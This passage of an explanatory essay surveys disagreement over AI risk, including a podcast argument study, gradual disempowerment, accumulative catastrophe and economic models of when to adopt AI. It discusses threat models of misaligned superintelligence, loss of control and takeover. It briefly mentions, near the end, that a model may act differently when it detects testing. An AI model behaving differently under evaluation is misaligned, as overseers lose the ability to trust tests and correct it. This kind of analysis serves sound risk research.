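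Estimates also depend on who is asked. In research on long-range forecasting, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Specialists may exaggerate the importance of their subject, or people who fear AI may be more likely to become specialists in its dangers. Another possibility is that superforecasters, though good at predicting elections and wars, know too little about AI. They earned their record on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so their record is only of limited help in choosing between these explanations.

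### What do optimists and pessimists disagree about?

A panel's average may not match any member's view. An average of 17% for misalignment could mean that everyone said 17%, or that half said 33% and the rest said 1%. The Delphi experts still disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes after three rounds. One wrote that harm would come from human values imprinted in a model, "not because AI has its own goals", while others thought misalignment could quickly become catastrophic.

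To find out where such arguments part ways, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews released between 2018 and March 2026. They used several AI models to pick out what each guest concluded about AI's risks and to break the supporting argument into premises. They sorted the premises into five types:

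- facts about the present
- forecasts
- causal claims, about what leads to what
- definitions
- value judgments.

People rarely spell out everything they assume, so the models also supplied premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left out.

This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk and 120 about employment. Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for claims that could not both be true. They separated root disagreements from the disagreements that follow from them. For example, two people might disagree about whether safety research will keep up with AI only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The root disagreement is then about the speed of improvement, and settling it would settle both questions.

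The table compares how often each type of premise appears in the paired arguments with how often it is the root of a disagreement.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Employment: share of premises | Employment: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
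| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk, and 86% of those over jobs, are about causal claims or forecasts. The podcast's guests spend much of their time stating facts about the present, but they seldom disagree about those facts or about what would be good or bad. Discussions of AI companions are different, because people argue over whether a relationship with a machine can count as a genuine human connection, which better data would not settle.

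Pessimists most often argue that extinction could come from a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, or from a technology that outpaces human oversight. Optimists reply that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or that a designed machine would lack the drives that evolution gave living things. On jobs, optimists rely on history. They argue in 18 cases that automating routine tasks moves people into better work, and in ten that new jobs make up for the old ones. Pessimists answer that the gains will go to a few people, or that history is no guide once machines can do mental work.

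Optimists and pessimists reached contradictory conclusions in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% of those on employment. This makes sense, because AI could raise average incomes and also ruin many people's careers, but it can't be both controllable and impossible to control. Some of the people arguing publicly about jobs may therefore be describing different effects of AI that could both occur.

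### Two examples

The AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. For example, he expects people's own AI assistants to block attempts to manipulate them with AI, much as spam filters block junk email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would keep a decisive lead for long.

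The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said on the same podcast that controlling a superintelligence permanently is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. Permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, even as it kept changing itself. People can recover from mistakes in most software and try again, but he thinks they couldn't do so after an existential disaster.

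Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether we can learn anything from past countermeasures about dangers where a single mistake would be irreversible. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so arguments about the value of human life would not change either's mind.

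Their conclusions are also less directly opposed than they sound. Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee safety forever, while LeCun says that the danger is manageable, and a danger can be manageable without any guarantee. Suppose that the chance of an irreversible failure was the same every year:

At 0.1% a year for a century: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

At 1% a year for a century: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

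Neither case offers a guarantee, but they justify very different levels of alarm. Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion, even if right, doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. LeCun's examples of past countermeasures don't show this either, because they come from threats that people survived.

On jobs, the study compares the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. They agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Altman says it will also improve some jobs and create others, leaving society richer, and he sees no cause for concern. Dalio accepts that automation helps on average but considers the job losses an emergency that needs a serious plan.

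Two of their root disagreements are causal. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether displaced workers will find their feet without help from the government. Economists could gather evidence on both. The others concern values, namely whether greater wealth is worth a less stable society, and whether the government should step in when a change benefits most people but badly hurts some. Altman and Dalio could agree on every employment figure and still disagree about those. So although values are the root of only 6.7% of disagreements about employment on average, they can matter a great deal in a particular dispute. (Dalio appeared more than 300 episodes before Altman, so they were also not looking at the same evidence.)

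### How far can the podcast study be trusted?

The sample is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. The more than 2,300 pairs on employment come from only 66 optimistic and 36 pessimistic conclusions, each used in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues account for this repetition in their margins of error, and the main pattern still holds. But all the guests talked to the same interviewer on a show that favours science and technology. Union leaders or displaced workers might have argued more about fairness.

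AI models also did most of the sorting. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none that were invented, which is reassuring about the extraction. But causal claims are hard to tell apart from forecasts. For example, "AI will concentrate wealth" predicts an outcome and names its cause, so the combined share of the two types is probably more reliable than either share alone.

A more serious worry is that people leave their values unstated, so researchers studying what they say could mistake silence for agreement. The models classified about 42% of value judgments as implicit. Koçak and colleagues included these, but that relies on the models correctly inferring what a speaker cares about.

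The findings are also of limited use for understanding how people rank the dangers, because the study compares optimists and pessimists about the same danger and never compares someone who puts jobs first with someone who puts extinction first. Those two people might need to agree on how many ruined careers are as bad as one death. This is a question of values, which the Delphi study answered through the thresholds in its scale. Values may therefore matter more when people rank the dangers than when they argue about either one alone.

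### Can discussion bring the two sides together?

Discussion may not settle the disagreement among experts, even if they differ mostly about causes and forecasts. An earlier project set up an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. Small groups of experts on both sides of the debate about AI risk spent months in structured discussion, but according to Koçak and colleagues, their views ended up not much closer. The project also concluded that the participants differed in their causal models, their forecasts, and their ideas of what intelligence and control are, and that moral conflict was not the main problem.

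Two very different methods agree, which strengthens the podcast study's finding. People had months of discussion in which to reveal values they might leave out of an interview, and a moral divide still did not emerge as the main cause of their disagreement.

People who share most of their values and accept the same facts can talk for months without agreeing, because talking doesn't produce new evidence about the future. LeCun and Yampolskiy could understand each other perfectly and still have no experiment that would show today whether a superintelligence would arrive gradually. Each would fall back on what he already believed about how technology develops. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration to resolve the disagreements that remained after their own three rounds. The earlier attempt gives little reason to expect this to work unless the participants also have new evidence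 to discuss.

Events seem to change some people's minds. Acemoglu has raised his estimate of how much work AI can do, and Christiano has come to see loss of control as a near-term risk. These are only two cases, and both men became more concerned while AI was improving quickly. A few years of slow progress or steady employment might make others less concerned.

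## Could economic disruption itself become a catastrophe?

Ranking economic disruption against catastrophe assumes that they are separate dangers. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and said Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. People on Twitter mocked the senator, because Altman had meant that AI might kill everyone. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, an essay written about two years later, calls the mockery reasonable but suggests that the two threats may be closer than they sound. If AI replaced almost all human work, people might have too little power to secure the resources they need to survive.

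### One cause for both dangers

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks unemployment and extinction are basically the same issue. *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) reduces the case for extinction to three steps: people build AI that can do everything better than they can, turn it into agents that act independently on their own wishes, and fail to give those agents the right wishes. Humans then find it harder to get resources and influence because they are competing with more capable agents that want something else.

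Killing everyone would be an extreme way for AI to win that competition. People usually get what they want by earning a salary, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and Grace expects such AI to beat them at all of these. She thinks that if people lost only their jobs, it would cause massive upheaval but probably not extinction. But she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy, so unemployment would be the most visible part of a general loss of power.

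This argument applies only to AI that surpasses people at everything. A system that does half of all office work could put millions out of a job without satisfying her first step. Grace also accepts that either danger could occur without the other. Unemployment might not lead to extinction if AI cared about people in the right way, and a very capable system could decide to kill everyone without causing unemployment first. She leaves out the case where AI faithfully serves owners who care little about anyone else. Most people could then lose their influence even if no AI had an agenda of its own.

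### How gradual disempowerment would work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how economic disruption could become a catastrophe without any sudden takeover, through a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. It argues that economies and governments have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they could not run without people. Votes and consumer choices give people some explicit control, but much of their influence comes from being needed.

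The process starts with employers, because a company that keeps its human staff when AI is cheaper and better will lose business to one that doesn't. Earlier machines moved people into other kinds of work, but AI could reduce the total amount of work people are needed to do.

Workers then lose influence. They can strike or resign, and they can spend their pay on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce it. As wages shrink as a share of the economy, companies have more reason to serve the owners of AI, or other companies that AI runs. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. In the worst case, the supply chains that feed people could decay because other uses of the land and energy are more profitable.

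Governments also come to need their citizens less. A state that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check. If AI drafts the laws and handles most legal work, the laws may become too complex for people to understand, let alone contest.

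Institutions can become less responsive to people even if elections continue. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz points out that people can strike, rebel, vote or stop being around to do the work, and that those in power know this. He expects this leverage to disappear.

These losses would reinforce one another. Companies can use the profits from replacing people to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may give governments unprecedented influence over culture, making it harder for citizens to organise. This matters because people normally use one kind of influence to protect another, for example by voting to protect their wages.

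### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose that a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from wages and 20 from AI capital, meaning the data centres, software and robots that do work in place of people. It is considering an education programme that would cost 5 units a year and raise wages by 10%. Later AI has replaced most workers, and the government collects 10 units from wages and 90 from AI capital. The programme would bring in this much extra tax each year:

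Before: 0.10 × 80 = 8

After: 0.10 × 10 = 1

Before the change, the programme makes a profit of 3 units, so even a selfish government would want it. Afterwards it loses 4 units, and only a government that cares about its citizens, or fears losing an election, would pay for it. Strikes also weaken, because a general strike that stopped all wages would cost the government 10% of its revenue, down from 80% before the change.

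*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, compares such a government with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. It says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on their citizens. Those two states better illustrate relative disempowerment, since their people are fairly comfortable but have little say in who governs them. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. However, most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government has never stopped needing them.

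Myerson gives a historical reason to take the link between work and political power seriously. Motors replaced human muscle, while the telegraph and its successors made human brains more useful by giving them more information to process. Large organisations therefore hired many more educated people, and he suggests that this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend because it replaces the work of "networkers", his term for people who could do their jobs over the internet during the Covid-19 pandemic. The jobs of "caretakers", who had to look after something in person, would be safer, but fewer people would direct large organisations. Myerson's link between the middle class and democracy is tentative, and democracy also spread for other reasons, such as the outcomes of wars.

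### Would people become poor, or only less important?

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, fell from 67.8% to 58.4% in the United States between 1987 and 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper estimates that further automation would reduce the labour share again but raise average wages.

Both can happen because workers can get a smaller share of a much larger total. If an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60%, they have 60 units. If output triples and their share halves, they have 90:

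300 × 0.30 = 90

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes how AI's effect on workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily employers can swap workers for AI. When the elasticity is above 1, more AI reduces the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. Wages fall only when it is above a second, higher threshold. The paper's estimates for today's economy lie between the two thresholds, which implies that more AI would reduce the labour share but not wages.

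Advanced AI might not stay in that range. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares an economy in which some essential tasks still need people with one in which AI can do all the thinking. In the first, people remain the bottleneck, so their work stays valuable and inequality eventually falls back towards its earlier level. In the second, human thinking makes up an ever smaller part of the total, and the human share of the economy can shrink towards zero. Nobody has to become poorer for this to happen. Suppose that the human part of an economy stays at 100 units while the AI part starts at 10 and doubles ten times:

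AI part: 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240

Human share: 100 ÷ (100 + 10,240) ≈ 1%

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds a reason why the change could reinforce itself. Investors can pay to build more AI but can't increase the number of people in the same way. As AI takes over a larger share of tasks, more savings flow into AI, which helps it take over still more.

These models show what follows from their assumptions about AI, but they don't test whether those assumptions are true. In each of them, automation can make society less equal without making people irrelevant, as long as important work needs people. The more extreme outcomes depend on AI replacing people in nearly everything, as does Grace's argument.

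### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Disempowerment could make people irrelevant in an economy that runs smoothly, and it could also leave a society too fragile to survive a shock. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence causes extinction or permanent decline. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society over time until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

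She illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and each round of resistance leads to more surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. None of these harms would end civilisation on its own, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to restore power, and the blackout makes people trust it even less.

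The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. That definition rules out a catastrophe caused by accumulating unemployment and mistrust, whatever the evidence. Under Kasirzadeh's definition, whether such harms could cause one is an empirical question. Her scenario is a thought experiment, though, so it shows how a collapse could happen without showing that it is likely. Societies have also survived wars and depressions that combined several of these harms.

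In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their shift in focus towards inequality and concentrated power roughly matches the move from decisive to accumulative risk. The important difference, they say, is that Kasirzadeh's scenario still relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They expect the resulting harms to be extremely serious but probably not existential.

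They don't argue for that last judgment directly, but other parts of the essay support it. They expect people to keep moving on to work that machines can't yet do, so human labour need not become superfluous even if AI could one day do everything people do today. They also think people can remain in control of AI and use laws to deal with its harms, as they eventually did with industrial machinery. If both claims are right, the losses in the disempowerment argument stop well short of complete disempowerment. If AI learns new tasks as fast as people invent them, the first claim fails and their judgment depends entirely on the second.

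### Would votes and property protect people?

People could lose their jobs and still have the legal right to govern. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company to make AI agents legally accountable, and considers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment. It replies that the money from automation has to go somewhere, and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

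This reply is stronger than pessimists sometimes allow. The weight of a vote doesn't depend on how economically useful the voter is, so a retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. A majority without work would also have an obvious reason to vote for taxes on AI.

But a vote has an effect only if officials carry out the result. Grace would say that people without competence or economic value have only the power that stronger parties grant them. That is already true of most individuals, who rely on courts and police because they could not defend their homes by force. They are protected because officials need the cooperation of millions of others in the same position. Universal unemployment would remove much of that protection at once.

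Owning part of the AI economy could give people an income without a job. Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital may not be enough. One reason is that owners have trouble controlling managers whose work they cannot follow, and an AI manager might be far harder to follow than a human one. Property is also already unequally distributed. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* warns that people made powerful by AI might use that power to resist redistribution. It also lists as open questions whether AI creates something like the resource curse and what would prevent it.

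*Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* argues that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would give people money to live on within the existing system but not necessarily any power over it.

### Would competition override people's wishes?

Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist replacing people to lose out to those who don't. Their argument that replacement would be hard to stop depends on this premise. Without it, voters could decide to keep people in important jobs and accept somewhat slower growth.

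Laws have ended similar races before. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines, where companies once saved money by neglecting safety. The race stopped when regulation made every company pay for safety, so careful companies were no longer at a disadvantage. A country could likewise require all its hospitals to keep human doctors in charge.

No government can impose such a rule on its rivals. Suppose that two countries start with equal economies, and that the one that keeps people in more jobs grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 6%. After 25 years, the faster economy is about twice as large:

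1.06²⁵ ÷ 1.03²⁵ ≈ 2.05

Many countries live safely beside neighbours twice their size, so countries facing this kind of competition still have choices. They have fewer if the gap in growth is much wider, or if the larger economy uses its wealth to build an army they cannot defeat. Military competition is therefore the most difficult case.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that disempowerment scenarios underestimate resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh both include only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He borrows an image from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Nuclear power is an example of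 such resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that a public backlash held it back in many countries despite its economic promise.

Jedlička's criticism weakens any claim that disempowerment is the natural result of present trends. But it is partly a point about timing, because workers can stop a factory only while it still depends on their labour, so they have to resist before they are fully replaced. People also have to recognise the danger. By October 2026 it had reached a mainstream audience through CBS News, but the headline, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, suggests that most people had not yet thought about it.

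Jedlička does not expect resistance to make the future calm, either. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society that people cause because they expect transformative AI, whether or not it arrives. Bank runs work this way, since customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of permanent unemployment could likewise lead to serious conflict before AI had replaced most workers. Economic disruption might then bring down institutions in a way that neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh describes.

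### Does moderate job loss lead to total displacement?

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of human agency and economic dignity at work. It draws on Kulveit and colleagues' idea that replacing human labour could weaken people's control over society. Its evidence includes a study of freelance websites, which found that advertisements for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release.

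That was a serious loss for the freelancers, but it is a long way from society no longer needing people. A moderate loss of work need not be the first stage of a total one. The fall in the American labour share is a useful comparison. If it continued in a straight line, the share would reach zero only after two centuries:

(67.8 − 58.4) ÷ 32 years ≈ 0.29 points a year

58.4 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 200 years

A straight-line forecast could easily be too high or too low, and automation was only one suggested cause of the decline, along with weaker unions and changes in market structure. The calculation shows only that the trend so far is too slow to cause disempowerment in anyone's lifetime. A much faster change would require AI that replaces people across nearly all work, and we can't infer from weak hiring of young programmers whether such AI is coming.

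A reader of *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* doubts that AI will ever automate nearly all human work, because nobody can list every task a human mind might do. People could not read 10,000 years ago or program 500 years ago. Once AI can do everything people do today, people may use it to do things that nobody can now imagine. The essay treats near-total automation as an assumption that people can reasonably dispute. The reader's examples show that human work has no fixed limit, but only people could learn to read or program when those skills were new. The reader also worries that change will come too fast for people to adapt, and that people may hand over so much of their thinking to AI that they can't take up the new possibilities.

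Large but partial job losses could be a catastrophe without leading to disempowerment. Acemoglu's warning about liberal democracy concerns unemployment of 50 to 70%, which would leave many people still in work. If a democracy collapsed as a result, that would meet the definition of a catastrophe, but people could in principle rebuild it, as several European countries did after 1945. Permanent disempowerment would also require that whoever rules next no longer needs people.

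### Could people notice and reverse the process?

Familiar statistics might give little warning of such a catastrophe. Average wages could rise while people's share of the economy shrank, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that inequality among humans could stay relatively limited even as the whole human economy became insignificant. Kasirzadeh expects an accumulative crisis to include temporary recoveries, any of which could be mistaken for its end.

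Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure disempowerment directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP. Researchers could also usefully track the share of government revenue that comes from wages, which shows how much a state depends on its workers. But neither figure measures political power. The wage share could be low because voters were firmly in charge and had chosen to tax AI heavily. It would also help to record how often governments adopt rules that AI companies oppose, and whether the companies obey them.

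*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that once AI has displaced workers, most of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* goes further and suggests asking which jobs people should never automate, such as some in politics and infrastructure. This differs from ordinary job protection because keeping people in command of the army and the courts might preserve a good deal of humanity's influence with very few jobs, whereas keeping a million cashiers at work would preserve little beyond their incomes.

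Reversing the process gets harder as people lose practice. A hospital that finds its AI unsatisfactory can return to human doctors next month if they still work there, but if the medical schools have closed, it will have to wait about ten years for new doctors. *Position* proposes that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. An early tax law would provide money for citizens and establish that the public has a claim on what AI produces, but a later government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal it.

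## Does irreversibility justify acting before a danger is understood?

Cochrane's advice to deal with AI's effects once they appear works if people can reverse those effects. For irreversible effects, economists have an argument for caution that doesn't require understanding the danger first. It assumes that people will learn more by waiting, and it is weaker if they would learn little or if waiting itself does permanent harm.

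### Option value

A standard example is a dam that would flood a valley. If a government builds the dam and then discovers that the valley was worth more than the electricity, it can't get the valley back. Waiting means going without some electricity, but it lets the government use what it learns, and it can still build if the valley turns out to be worth little. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open option value, or quasi-option value.

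*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting a project. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) described the "irreversibility effect", in which a rational person who expects to know more before later decisions commits to less today. People seem to behave this way too. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for the effect in subjects' choices.

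The argument corrects a mistake in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which often replaces an uncertain outcome with its average and so ignores the chance to learn. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. But irreversibility is only one drawback among others. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's own warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

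### A worked example

Suppose a new technology brings benefits worth 10 units in each of two periods. It has a 5% chance of proving harmful after the first period, in which case people stop using it and lose the second benefit. The harm amounts to 30 units if it ends as soon as they stop, or 300 if it persists for ten periods.

Deploy now, harm ends at once: 10 + (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 30) = 18

Deploy now, harm persists: 10 + (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 300) = 4.5

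Wait one period and learn the truth: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

People should deploy the technology now if they can end the harm at once, but otherwise they should wait, even though it is 95% likely to be safe.

Waiting gives up 10 units for certain to avoid a possible loss. If the harm is lasting and the loss is 300 units, waiting is better when the probability of harm is above 3.3%, because 300 × 0.033 is about 10. The threshold would be 33% if the harm ended at once and 0.33% if it lasted a hundred periods. The decision therefore requires only a judgment about whether the probability is above the threshold, though critics doubt that even this judgment has a sound basis for an AI catastrophe.

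A planner who forgot that people could learn would wrongly deploy now, because he would compare only that option, worth 4.5, with never deploying, worth nothing.

### How slowly should a risky technology spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it could not then switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

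In this model society learns simply by watching the years pass. In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that there will be a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. If one is coming, there is about a 37% chance that it will not have happened after 20 years. Two quiet decades would therefore reduce the 20% to about 8%:

(0.2 × 0.37) ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 0.08

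They also assume that a disaster would cost each affected sector between one and five times its output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. The best policy is then to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up adoption as the danger looks less likely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

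If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption because it makes a disaster worse and because more of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller part of the total. This holds only when the damage would exceed the benefits; otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

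Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies would generally adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Companies might also start with the wrong uses, since disinformation that is disastrous for democracy can be profitable for a social media platform. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, but this is a prediction, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman describe the pace society should choose. If Acemoglu and Lensman are right about companies' incentives, society can't rely on getting that pace without regulation.

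The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman say there is huge uncertainty about the inputs. The 20%, for example, is the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser misuses. Acemoglu and Lensman also measure all damage in lost output, which suits a cyberattack better than extinction.

### What if people learn only by using AI?

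The assumption that time alone reveals the danger matters more than any of those numbers. Suppose that in the worked example waiting teaches people nothing. After one period they would face the same 5% chance of lasting harm, with only one period of benefits left:

Deploy late without learning: 10 − (0.05 × 300) = −5

They would do better never to deploy, which is worth 0, and better still to deploy at once, which is worth 4.5. If waiting might not reveal the truth, the chance that it does would have to be above about 47% for waiting to be better than deploying at once, since 0.47 × 9.5 is about 4.5.

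Gans (2025) makes a related objection in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He argues that if regulators learn from the real-world use of AI, this generally favours faster adoption, because problems come to light sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess outside real markets.

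If use is what teaches people, they can start small. Suppose that a tenth of the economy tries the technology for one period, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of any harm, and that this reveals the truth:

Small trial: 1 + (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 30) = 9

That is twice as good as deploying everywhere and almost as good as learning by waiting. But it relies on a small trial doing only a small amount of harm. If a trial could release a virus or an AI agent that spread everywhere, the whole 300 units would be at stake:

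Small trial, unlimited harm: 1 + (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 300) = −4.5

This is why Gans's argument is more convincing for jobs and schools than for loss of control. A city can try AI tutors in ten schools and stop if the pupils learn less, but nobody can run a small trial of an uncontrollable superintelligence and stop it if it goes badly.

Fisher and Hanemann point out that people can often learn about a danger without exposing themselves to it. An oil company has to drill to find out how much oil there is, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. Testing AI on simulated networks is more like the biologists' work, although a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Much of the case for delay therefore depends on whether researchers use the time to study the danger, since a pause without that research would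 bring few benefits to offset its drawbacks.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, account for learning from both use and the passage of time. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, under which regulators cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. In their model the company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others, or gains more from success. They prove that no other kind of policy guarantees a better result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how far its interests differ from society's. If the company goes slower than the cap, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and its caution benefits society too.

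But the regulator still needs its own estimates of the danger and the benefits to set the cap. The proof addresses the regulator's ignorance about the company, which is a real problem when so much evidence stays inside AI laboratories, but not ignorance about AI itself.

### How much risk of extinction would growth justify?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers the risk of human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). For illustration, he supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it.

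Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable compared with another dollar. In Jones's model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. The ten is the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income halves the value of another dollar, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they should not start in either case.

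So two people can agree completely about the danger and disagree about whether to accept it. The same is true in Jones's other version of the model, where AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value, and its values of 1 and 2 correspond to the two cases above.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
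|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because money can improve someone's life only up to a limit. Longer lives can justify much more risk. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, people would be risking their lives for more life, which doesn't lose its value the way extra money does.

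These thresholds are probably too high for anyone who values humanity's survival for its own sake. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. The table also leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Someone who would accept a risk rather than never use AI might still prefer to wait five years to reduce that risk.

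### How much should governments spend on reducing the risk?

Society can also pay to make AI safer while companies continue to develop it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that US agencies typically place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

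How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, half of which people could eliminate. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or about $13,000 per American per year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

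Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in most of the rest, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the best level from 15.8% to zero.

The average of the best budgets across the simulations may not be the best budget for a government that doesn't know which simulation describes the real world. Nobody has measured what a trillion dollars of safety research would achieve, either. The calculation is most useful for showing that ordinary values for human life can justify large spending on a risk of only 1%. Someone who wants to spend nothing has to believe that the risk is far lower or that the money would be wasted.

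### The precautionary principle and the cost of delay

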